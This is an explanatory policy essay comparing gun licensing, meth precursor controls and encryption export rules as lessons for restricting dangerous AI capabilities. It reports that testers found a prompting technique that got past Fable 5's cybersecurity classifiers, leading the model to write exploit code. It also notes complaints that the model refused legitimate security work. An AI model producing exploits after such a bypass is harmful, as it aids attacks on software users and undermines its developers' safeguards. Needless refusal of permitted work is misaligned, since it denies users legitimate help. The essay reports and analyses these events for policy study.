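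Sceptics analysed much the same data and found less evidence of an effect. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for sudden breaks in the trend without assuming when they would occur, and concluded that the reforms had no large effect on firearm homicide or suicide. This kind of test detects abrupt drops well but is poor at detecting the slow decline that a gradual change in who owns guns would probably produce. Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, forecast each type of death from its earlier trend, and only firearm suicide departed from the forecast in a way the law might explain.

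*The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) compared gun deaths with other kinds of death. Suicides without guns were falling by 4.4% a year, so something besides gun law was presumably saving lives. Gilmour and colleagues, who did the research, think state laws from 1991 probably mattered more than the national agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020) describes how Victoria and other states had already extended registration to rifles and restricted military-style weapons after shootings in the 1980s and early 1990s.

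*The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, by Ramchand and Saunders, finds the evidence strongest for fewer firearm suicides, fewer mass shootings and fewer women killed.

The ban and the licences came in together, so their effects can't be cleanly separated, but the type of death offers a hint. Semi-automatic rifles make it easier to kill many people quickly, so a fall in mass shootings suggests that the ban helped. They make very little difference to suicides, so a fall in those is better evidence for licensing, safe storage and fewer guns in homes. Australians now own more than 4 million registered guns, a record according to SBS's *Will new gun laws make Australians safer?* (2026), but the restrictions on semi-automatics remain.

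### The licence behind the Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police shot dead one attacker, Sajid Akram, and charged his son Naveed with 15 counts of murder. Farid reports in *'Privilege, not a right'* that the father had a licence and legally owned six guns, some of which were used in the attack. The son, who lived with his father, had been the subject of a terrorism investigation.

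Police first said that Akram's licence dated from 2015, then corrected themselves. The Nightly's *Bondi shooting* reports that an earlier application lapsed in 2016 because he never had the required photograph taken. He applied again in 2020 and got the licence in 2023. The state premier blamed the three-year wait on a bureaucratic mishap, according to AP. So a slow process that refused by default gave the public no extra protection, because nobody used the time to examine the application more closely.

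The registry that issues firearms licences in New South Wales (NSW) was short of staff who could check intelligence on applicants. An inquiry heard that it had removed the post of senior intelligence analyst, the person who could search databases of suspected terrorists, and didn't fill it again until February 2025. Accounts differ on when the post was removed, but it was empty when Akram got his licence. Patrick reports in *Top NSW police officer criticises federal security agencies over terror intelligence* that a manager had warned in 2023 of risks to public safety. The officer in charge of the registry told the inquiry that she had to intervene personally before one intelligence agency would share information.

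How Akram came to be approved was still under examination in May 2026. The interim report of the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026) said that no agency had identified a legal gap that stopped it from preventing the attack, as quoted in Sporting Shooter's *Royal Commission says pre-Bondi laws were no problem*. The commission also recommended an updated national firearms agreement and a gun buyback. The finding and the recommendations may be consistent, although the magazine sees a contradiction. Police may have had the power to refuse Akram but lacked the information to do so, and a limit on guns reduces the damage when police fail to identify a dangerous person. The final report is due by 14 December 2026.

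NSW didn't wait for it. The state passed new laws within two weeks of the attack, and they combine all three kinds of control:

- The NSW Government capped ownership at four guns, or ten for farmers and sports shooters, and moved some fast-firing types into a category mainly for farmers.
- Since 1 July 2026 new licences last two years instead of five, according to the NSW Government's *Next phase of firearms reforms take effect* (2026).
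- Before anyone acquires a gun, the police commissioner must be satisfied that no agency has ever investigated the buyer, or anyone the buyer lives or associates with, for terrorism offences.

New South Wales began a buyback on 2 November that pays up to A$1,000 for a gun over the limit, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Australia's national government passed laws in January for a buyback and tighter licence checks. The Jakarta Post's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reports that the capital territory has signed up. Several other states refused to join.

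The cap would have left Akram with four guns, enough for two attackers. The rule about investigations would have stopped him if the registry had had information about his son. It will also stop people the police investigated and cleared, as well as their housemates, though nearly all of these people will be harmless.

The shorter licence term might have mattered most. A two-year licence issued in 2023 would have expired in 2025, almost certainly before the attack, and by February of that year the registry had an analyst again. But frequent renewal makes more work for the registry. NSW has more than 260,000 licences, so renewals will rise from about 52,000 a year to 130,000, and the registry plans to have three analysts.

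Opponents are trying to repeal the laws. At a hearing in November, the head of a shooters' group said that licensed owners were among the most vetted people in the state and had nothing to do with the attack (*‘Something has failed’*, The Queenslander, 2026). However, one of the attackers was a licensed owner. Leon Elski, who had shielded his eight-year-old daughter with his body at Bondi, supported the laws but was willing to discuss the details.

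### Applying this to AI models

A record check can catch only people with a record. If 30% of would-be criminals have one and the check finds 95% of those, it catches 28.5% of all would-be criminals. In the earlier example of 50,000 applicants for an exploit-writing model, about 36 of the 50 criminals would get in. If 5% of legitimate applicants were still refused, screening would be the best choice only when the harm from one misuse was between about 175 and 1,330 times the benefit to one legitimate user. At 90% detection, that range would be 56 to 9,490. A quick check against sanctions lists and past bans is therefore a reason to offer a somewhat risky capability, but not a very dangerous one.

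Approval also becomes outdated. If a user turns dangerous at a random moment, the next scheduled check is on average half a term away, which is two and a half years for a five-year licence and one year for a two-year licence. An AI company can do much better because it sees how people use the model and can cut off their access in seconds, without having to seize a weapon. It can't take back an exploit it has already delivered, so how quickly it acts matters more than the length of the term.

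An AI company can also give an applicant a weaker model or a lower tier while it decides, as Anthropic does with its security programme, whereas a gun dealer with an unanswered check can only hand over the gun or withhold it. Waiting then harms the applicant less, which lowers d in the rule above and makes it reasonable to hold back the most dangerous capability on much weaker suspicion.

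## Controls on precursor chemicals

Precursor chemicals allow a closer comparison of bans and screening than Australia's gun reforms do, because governments have tried several controls on the same product. American states limited how much of one cold medicine anyone could buy, then tracked buyers by computer. Two required a prescription. The European Union bars the public from buying certain bomb ingredients above a set concentration, but lets each country license exceptions.

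### Three controls on a cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also the key ingredient in most of the methamphetamine made in small American laboratories. According to *Drug Control* (2013), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, police recorded more than 24,000 "lab incidents" (seizures of labs, dump sites or equipment) in 2004, the most ever. These labs harm people who have never used the drug, because they catch fire, expose children to toxic chemicals and contaminate houses. Cleaning up an average site can cost about $50,000.

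Thirty-five states restricted sales between 2004 and 2006, and the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then set a national minimum. *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary* (Droppers, 2021), a briefing for Oregon legislators, lists the act's main rules. Pharmacies must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, verify each buyer's identity and record every sale in a logbook. A customer can buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

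A pharmacy's paper logbook doesn't show what a customer bought at other pharmacies. Many states therefore adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which links pharmacies' records and alerts the clerk to refuse a sale that would put the buyer over the limit. It also blocks sales to underage buyers and people convicted of making methamphetamine. In 2011 the system recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked another 435,000, or 2.7% of attempts.

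Oregon, from July 2006, and Mississippi, from July 2010, instead required a prescription, so a doctor screened each applicant by deciding whether they needed the medicine. The federal limit is much cruder because it treats a hay fever sufferer and a drug maker the same until one reaches 9 grams.

### Fewer labs

Sales limits closed many labs. States adopted them at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, could compare states that had limits with states that didn't yet. They estimated that the limits cut the number of labs in a state by 36% but cut production capacity by only about a quarter, because small labs closed more often than the biggest ones. They could count only the labs that police discovered. If the logbooks helped police find a larger share of labs, the number of labs actually fell by more than 36%.

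The benefit didn't last everywhere. Lab incidents rose again after 2007, partly because makers adopted a simpler small-scale method and partly because of "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy the legal maximum and pool it. Tracking didn't prevent the rise. GAO gives these counts of lab incidents for the three states that had used tracking the longest:

| State | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
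|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

The numbers in the table might have been higher without tracking, so they don't show that it was useless. But it is hard to see how a limit on each person's purchases could stop smurfing. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to collect 664 grams, and the system blocked them once. Eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time without exceeding the federal limit, so the false IDs mostly hid who they were.

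Prescription rules look better. In Mississippi, reported lab incidents fell 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. But incidents also fell by more than half in most neighbouring states, and part of that drop may reflect reduced reporting. From February to October 2011 the federal government had no money to help clean up labs, so local police had less reason to report them.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, addressed this problem with synthetic control, the weighted-average method from the gun studies. In the two years after the rule, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic version of the state. None of the 49 other places the researchers tested showed as large an effect.

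Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, all of which GAO classes as tracking states, made up nearly three quarters of the synthetic Mississippi. The 77% figure therefore comes close to comparing prescriptions directly with tracking, and prescriptions did much better. The main remaining doubt is that seizures also depend on how hard the police look.

The evidence from Oregon is much less clear. GAO used a statistical model and attributed a fall of more than 90% to the prescription rule. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, cites a 2012 analysis that found no effect. Oregon is a weaker test than Mississippi because its incidents had already fallen 63% in the year before the rule, leaving very few labs for the rule to close, and because the federal law took effect within a few months of the rule, so it is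 hard to say which law closed them.

People could still evade the prescription rules by buying pseudoephedrine in another state. Pharmacies in neighbouring states recorded more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi IDs, and when Oregon investigators could trace the pseudoephedrine found in a lab, it had always come from out of state. Alabama and Arkansas responded by requiring Mississippi residents to have prescriptions. Methamphetamine makers could also have used forged prescriptions or dishonest doctors, but police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO they knew of no such cases.

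### The cost to patients

In 2009, the last full year before Mississippi began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, the state's pharmacies supplied about 749,000 packs or prescriptions of it. In 2011 they supplied 191,000, nearly all on prescription. Some of the 558,000 drop was pseudoephedrine that had been going to methamphetamine makers, and some was purchases that moved to other states, but nobody knows how much was due to people with colds going without.

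These patients didn't obviously switch to phenylephrine, the main non-prescription substitute, whose sales fell slightly. They may not have lost much by not switching, because an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously in 2023 that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant at the usual oral dose.

GAO did not estimate the cost to patients because it had no data on what a prescription cost them. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that an extra prescription costs a patient $20 in time and fees, and each missing pack represents $5 of lost relief. Over two years at the 2011 rate, 341,000 extra prescriptions and 1.1 million missing packs would cost about $12.4 million, or about $4,700 for each of the 2,637 labs that the rule apparently prevented.

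An Indiana police agency estimated that responding to one lab can cost it more than $2,000. If 6% of the prevented labs would also have needed a $50,000 clean-up, the rule was worth its cost, even without counting burns and neglected children. The $20 and $5 are guesses, and the sales figures leave out Walmart, so the real cost may be higher. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the rule to seem like a bad choice in 2011. Doctors' and pharmacists' associations in the two states also reported little extra work, partly because patients could get a prescription by telephone.

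### Production moves abroad

Closing labs had much less effect on the supply of methamphetamine. Dobkin and colleagues found no change in its price, in drug arrests, or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for amphetamines. The Mississippi study also found no effect on price. A shortage should have raised the price, because addicted users don't cut back much when the drug gets more expensive.

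Imports explain most of this. In 2004, American labs, excluding the largest, supplied only about 35% of the country's methamphetamine, according to federal estimates. Large Mexican producers supplied much of the rest, and they didn't buy cold medicine from pharmacies. Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study that estimated that the retail restrictions more than doubled domestic production costs. But imports rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border. This switch cancelled 62–83% of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

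Controls on bulk suppliers had larger effects. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 federal crackdown that cut off a major source of precursors. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Prices returned to normal in four months, and most of the other measures were close to their old levels within 18 months.

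Giommoni and colleagues counted 37 controls and judged 14 of them effective. These included 5 of the 10 controls on wholesale trade, 7 of the 25 on retail sales, and both closures of companies that were supplying traffickers. This count overstates the success of retail rules, because a rule such as Mississippi's could qualify by closing labs without making the drug scarcer. It makes sense that retail controls succeeded less often, because making pseudoephedrine takes a large and complex industrial process, so there are few factories to watch but tens of thousands of pharmacies.

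Even when controls worked, their effect was usually temporary. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2026 that traffickers were still changing their ingredients in response to new rules.

Oregon repealed its prescription rule in 2021, effective January 2022. Representative Bill Post, who sponsored the repeal, said of the rule, "It worked. Meth labs went way down to almost nothing," according to the Bend Bulletin's *Prescription would no longer be needed for pseudoephedrine* (2021). But production had since moved to Mexico, and Post objected to sending people to a doctor for a cold remedy, the Portland Tribune (2021) reported. Pharmacies now check ID and track sales electronically. Mississippi made the same change at the same time. A supporter there pointed to smuggled methamphetamine, and some patients had complained that non-prescription decongestants were too weak, the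 Associated Press reported.

The drug industry also wanted the change. CHPA (2021), the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, called Oregon's repeal a major victory for consumers and noted that 37 other states already used the tracking system. Manufacturers pay for that system, which lets their products stay on sale without a prescription. This doesn't make tracking a bad idea, but the companies that fund it have more reason to keep sales legal than to stop smurfing.

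Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that the controls probably did more good than harm at first. Meth makers then found other supplies, while people with colds still faced the restrictions. Their argument is stronger against prescription rules than against ID checks, which take a patient a minute or two. It also assumes that the labs wouldn't come back after repeal. If the prescription rules were still deterring small labs in 2021, a low number of labs was a reason to keep the rules. Only data from the years after repeal can show whether they were.

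### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Some ingredients of home-made bombs are also ordinary products for cleaning, gardening or hobbies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls some of these products more strictly than others. It limits the concentration of each restricted substance that the public can buy. For some substances, it also sets a higher limit up to which a country may issue licences. A separate list covers substances that anyone can buy but whose sales sellers must monitor.

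| Product | Private buyer | Business buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Substance on the watch list | Can buy | Can buy |
| Restricted substance, up to the first limit | Can buy | Can buy |
| Restricted substance, between the limits | Needs a licence, in countries that issue them | Can buy after a check |
| Restricted substance, above the second limit | Cannot buy | Can buy after a check |

The ban covers possession and use as well as purchase, so a private person can't lawfully get around it by ordering from another country. Business buyers must show who they are, what trade they're in and what they want the product for. The seller keeps this information for 18 months and can skip the check for a customer it has verified within the past year, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

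A country that issues licences must consider the applicant's need for the substance, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product or a different substance would work instead. The EU's 2013 rules had given countries a third option for a few substances, much like the American logbook, under which a buyer only had to show ID and let the seller record the sale. The 2019 regulation abolished that option.

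Sellers must also report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, whether or not they complete the sale. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for, refuses to show ID, wants an unusual amount or insists on an odd way of paying. The duty extends to online marketplaces. It also applies to products below the limits, so sellers may have to report someone who buys a suspicious quantity of a legal product.

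Such a report led to arrests in Germany in April 2015. Staff at a shop in the Frankfurt area told police about a couple who had bought a large amount of a bomb ingredient. Police watched the couple, arrested them and found a pipe bomb in their home, and the authorities called off a nearby cycling race. A court later convicted the man of explosives and weapons offences but couldn't establish that he had planned an attack, so even in this clear success nobody can say how many lives the report saved.

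It is difficult to compare the results of outright bans and licences. The European Commission names five attacks with home-made explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five happened under the weaker 2013 rules, so they are evidence that those rules didn't keep ingredients from every attacker, but not evidence about the current rules, which have applied since February 2021. Attacks are also too rare to compare country by country, and a bomber can buy ingredients in one member state and use them in another.

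EU countries must send the European Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, licence applications and licences issued. These figures can show how busy each country's system is, but reports could rise because there are more plots, because shopkeepers are more alert or because there are more false alarms. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* lists 2 February 2026 as the deadline for a full evaluation of the regulation.

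In the meantime, the choice depends mostly on how many private people have a good reason to want the stronger product, because the running cost of a licensing system counts against it in the break-even condition given earlier. Suppose a licensing office costs €200,000 a year. That is €20 per applicant if 10,000 people apply, but €1,000 if only 200 do. Most hobbyists would probably gain less than €1,000 from using the stronger product instead of a weaker one. A small country might therefore sensibly ban a product that a large one licenses, even if both face the same danger.

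A ban is also simpler for shops, which can refuse every private customer without checking whether a licence is genuine. But licensing gives the police a list of people who hold the substance and a chance to refuse some applicants. Neither approach does much to stop a bomber who has a real business or can convincingly fake one, because both exempt business buyers.

### Limits and reports for AI

The EU's middle category is a good model for AI capabilities that are useful to many people and dangerous in strong form. Anthropic already does something similar when it lets the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them. However, nobody can measure the danger of an answer as precisely as a laboratory can measure the concentration of a chemical, so AI developers have to set limits by task, which leaves more room for mistakes.

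AI companies could more easily copy the practice of asking whether a weaker product would be enough. Anthropic requires applicants for its highest cybersecurity tier to explain what they can't do with the tier below. Asking the same of everyone who applies for more than the public version would take little effort.

Quantity limits would work against some kinds of misuse. Suppose a penetration tester needs five exploits a week and a criminal gang wants 500. A cap of ten a week wouldn't affect the tester, but the gang would need 50 accounts. At $10,000 per successful false identity, as in the earlier example, those accounts would cost $500,000. The gang could get around the cap by smurfing, recruiting people who pass the identity check honestly. A cap also wouldn't stop someone who needs only one exploit to attack a hospital or one protocol to make a virus.

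American police found a drawback to refusing suspicious buyers automatically. Before Tennessee and Indiana joined NPLEx, their systems recorded purchases over the limit but didn't block them. Exceeding the limit was a crime, so officers could use the record to make an arrest or get a warrant to search a house. NPLEx blocks the extra sale, and the buyer stays within the limit next time. Officers told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify and investigations slower.

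An AI company faces the same problem when its classifier blocks a request and nobody looks at it again. Letting the request through to gather evidence would be a poor solution, since one exploit can do far more damage than one box of cold medicine. It would be better to refuse the request and also report it, as EU sellers can. As with DNA orders, a person would have to review each case before the company reported it. The chikungunya investigation, which began with one blocked request, shows that this can work on a small scale.

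The number of refusals is a bad measure of success. NPLEx blocked the sale of more than 480,000 boxes of pseudoephedrine in 2011, but Kentucky, which had used tracking for three years, had four times as many meth lab incidents that year as in 2008. Price was a better measure in the drug market because it showed whether buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. For AI, testers could measure, before and after a restriction, how much time and money an attacker needs to get equivalent help from any source, including open-weight models. If neither changes much, most of the misuse has probably moved to another model.

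Displacement is also a bigger problem for AI restrictions than it was for Mississippi's precursor controls. Methamphetamine labs can burn down the houses they are in, so Mississippi benefited from closing its labs even though the drug kept arriving from Mexico. An exploit does the same damage to a hospital whichever company's model was used to write it, so restricting one company's model has no similar benefit if attackers switch to another.

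## Export controls on cryptography and AI models

Methamphetamine production took years to shift to Mexico, but software can move abroad in seconds because anyone with a copy can send it. Even so, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners until 2000, and in June 2026 it tried to do the same with two AI models.

### Weak keys for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and US law classed it as a munition, on the same list as missiles and tanks. A company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software for export if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Inside the United States, companies could sell encryption of any strength.

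A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and one way to break encryption is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. The strong products sold domestically often used 128-bit keys, which have 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. The table shows how this affects the search time for computers that can try every 40-bit key in an hour.

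| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 1 hour |
| 56 bits | About 72,000 trillion | 7.5 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 trillion times the age of the universe |

Breaking export-grade encryption took longer than an hour in the 1990s, but it was still practical. In 1995 a French student used his institute's computers to break a 40-bit message from the Netscape web browser in eight days. In early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley completed a similar search in three and a half hours. Export-grade encryption therefore kept out a nosy colleague but not an intelligence agency, as the limit was intended to do.

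Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and one with 40-bit encryption to everyone else. Americans had to declare that they were eligible before they could get the stronger version, so many didn't bother and used the weaker one.

### Why the policy gave way

The controls covered only American products, but a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A German bank that couldn't buy 128-bit encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere, so the rule cost American companies sales without keeping the bank's messages readable.

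Americans also found ways to publish. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code (the instructions as programmers write them) as a book. The export rules didn't cover books, so anyone abroad could buy it and scan the pages.

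Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. In 1996 a federal judge agreed with him that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel upheld the result by two votes to one in May 1999. LMG Security (2026) describes *Bernstein* as the case that established this protection, which slightly overstates its effect. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment covers source code, though the government may still regulate what the code does.

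In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of the policy at Congress's request. Its committee included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and 13 of its 16 members had seen classified evidence. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, partly because it protects banks and companies from criminals and foreign spies. It estimated that export controls lost companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. It wanted the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. It also found that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified material.

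The US government had hoped to avoid the choice between strong and weak encryption with the Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993. The chip would give telephones strong encryption, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant could combine the halves to decrypt calls. Hardly anyone outside the government bought a telephone with the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T showed that users could disable police access while keeping the encryption.

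In late 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules. It also allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys, at first mainly from companies that promised to build key recovery into their products. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

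### The intelligence case

The controls were more reasonable than this history suggests. The NSA's work depended on reading foreign messages, and the controls could help even if some people got around them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and much of that software was American. A careful adversary could get strong encryption elsewhere, but many would not take the trouble. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told Congress that the laptop of Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up American airliners over the Pacific, contained encrypted files about the plot.

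The Research Council's committee accepted that the agencies would lose information to strong encryption, which was a reason for relaxing the rules slowly. The policy probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for most of the 1990s, giving the agencies their own adaptation buffer. Nobody without access to secret records can say how much useful intelligence they collected in that time. But the weak keys the policy allowed exposed honest users to anyone else with enough computers, a group that grew every year.

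### FREAK and Logjam

Programmers had built export-grade encryption into the software behind secure websites, and many left it there to keep old programs working after the export rules were relaxed in 2000. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, named FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker exploit this weak encryption against people whose own software supported strong encryption.

When researchers announced FREAK in March, it affected about 37% of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public site. Logjam, announced in May, affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. A user was at risk only if the browser also had the flaw and an attacker could interfere with the connection, so presumably only a tiny share of people were harmed. Still, the rule had exposed ordinary users, including Americans, 15 years after it stopped serving any purpose.

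A hosted AI model carries less of this risk because Anthropic can remove a bad classifier from every conversation at once, whereas each website's owner had to find and delete the old encryption. The risk is greater when a government requires a weakness in software that people download and keep.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version and had strict cybersecurity classifiers, while Mythos 5 was only for Project Glasswing's partners.

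Researchers testing Fable 5 for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt it that got past the classifiers. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

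The two sides describe the next day differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official as saying the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign. A French engineer in Boston could have kept access with a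 green card, but not with a temporary work visa.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check which of its users were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### How dangerous was the finding?

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Amazon report may not have been the only reason for the export limits. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), Albergotti reported White House suspicions that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Officials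 had found that Anthropic's growing list of partners included a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China.

If that was the real worry, the government could have used a much narrower remedy. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had cut off a telecommunications firm weeks earlier, soon after the government asked. Anthropic also says officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos during the talks about Fable.

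Officials can fairly reply that they didn't know on 12 June how far the bypass reached. A company that knew the model well had warned them about a product whose maker had called the underlying abilities too dangerous to release. The earlier rule for unfinished gun checks favours waiting when a delay causes little disruption and the possible harm is large, and a pause of a day or two would have caused fairly little disruption. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. IAPP reports that a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort".

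But the order had no end date, and the finding looks minor. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique uncovered a few simple flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over something so narrow would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration. The harm that Fable added beyond the next best tool was therefore close to zero in this case.

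Those are the company's own tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, also told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day.

Many of her colleagues agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. The letter had just over 40 signatures on the Sunday after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on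 administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that they also asked the government to give companies time to fix problems and to impose only the restrictions that safety required.

The first part of their argument is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. In the same letter, they joked about how much legitimate security work Fable refused, so losing it can't have hurt defenders very badly. The second part is the old argument about foreign encryption products, applied to Kimi instead of a German supplier.

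Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks. That is a good reason to guard Mythos, but Anthropic says Amazon's technique didn't unlock those abilities in Fable.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had tested other models against the same standard. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. An administration official had already told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That may be true of their overall abilities, but it doesn't explain why weaker models could reproduce Amazon's finding.

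### Is using a model an export?

Someone who bought an encryption program in 1995 received a copy of it, whereas someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as the main difficulty in applying export law, because the capability crosses the border without the technology.

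Harvard Law Review finds the government's position weak because the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and its rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of software that computers run. The government's best reply is that foreign developers can train their own models on Claude's answers, so access to Claude can give them some of the technology.

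*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority "plausible". The export rules also cover information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers could qualify. But Rozenshtein doubts that the rules cover every use of a model from abroad. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

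Lutnick applied a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries to every foreigner, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the customer regained access without a ruling. The government had similarly relaxed the encryption rules before the courts reached a final decision in *Bernstein*.

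### The return of both models

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, with all its classifiers, remained unavailable to everyone.

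This order makes some sense because the government could judge each of 100 organisations, but it couldn't do that for the whole public.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. This affects all users, including the Americans the order was never meant to restrict, just as many Americans in the 1990s ended up with the browser made for export.

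Researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards do not seem to have justified 18 days of controls.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

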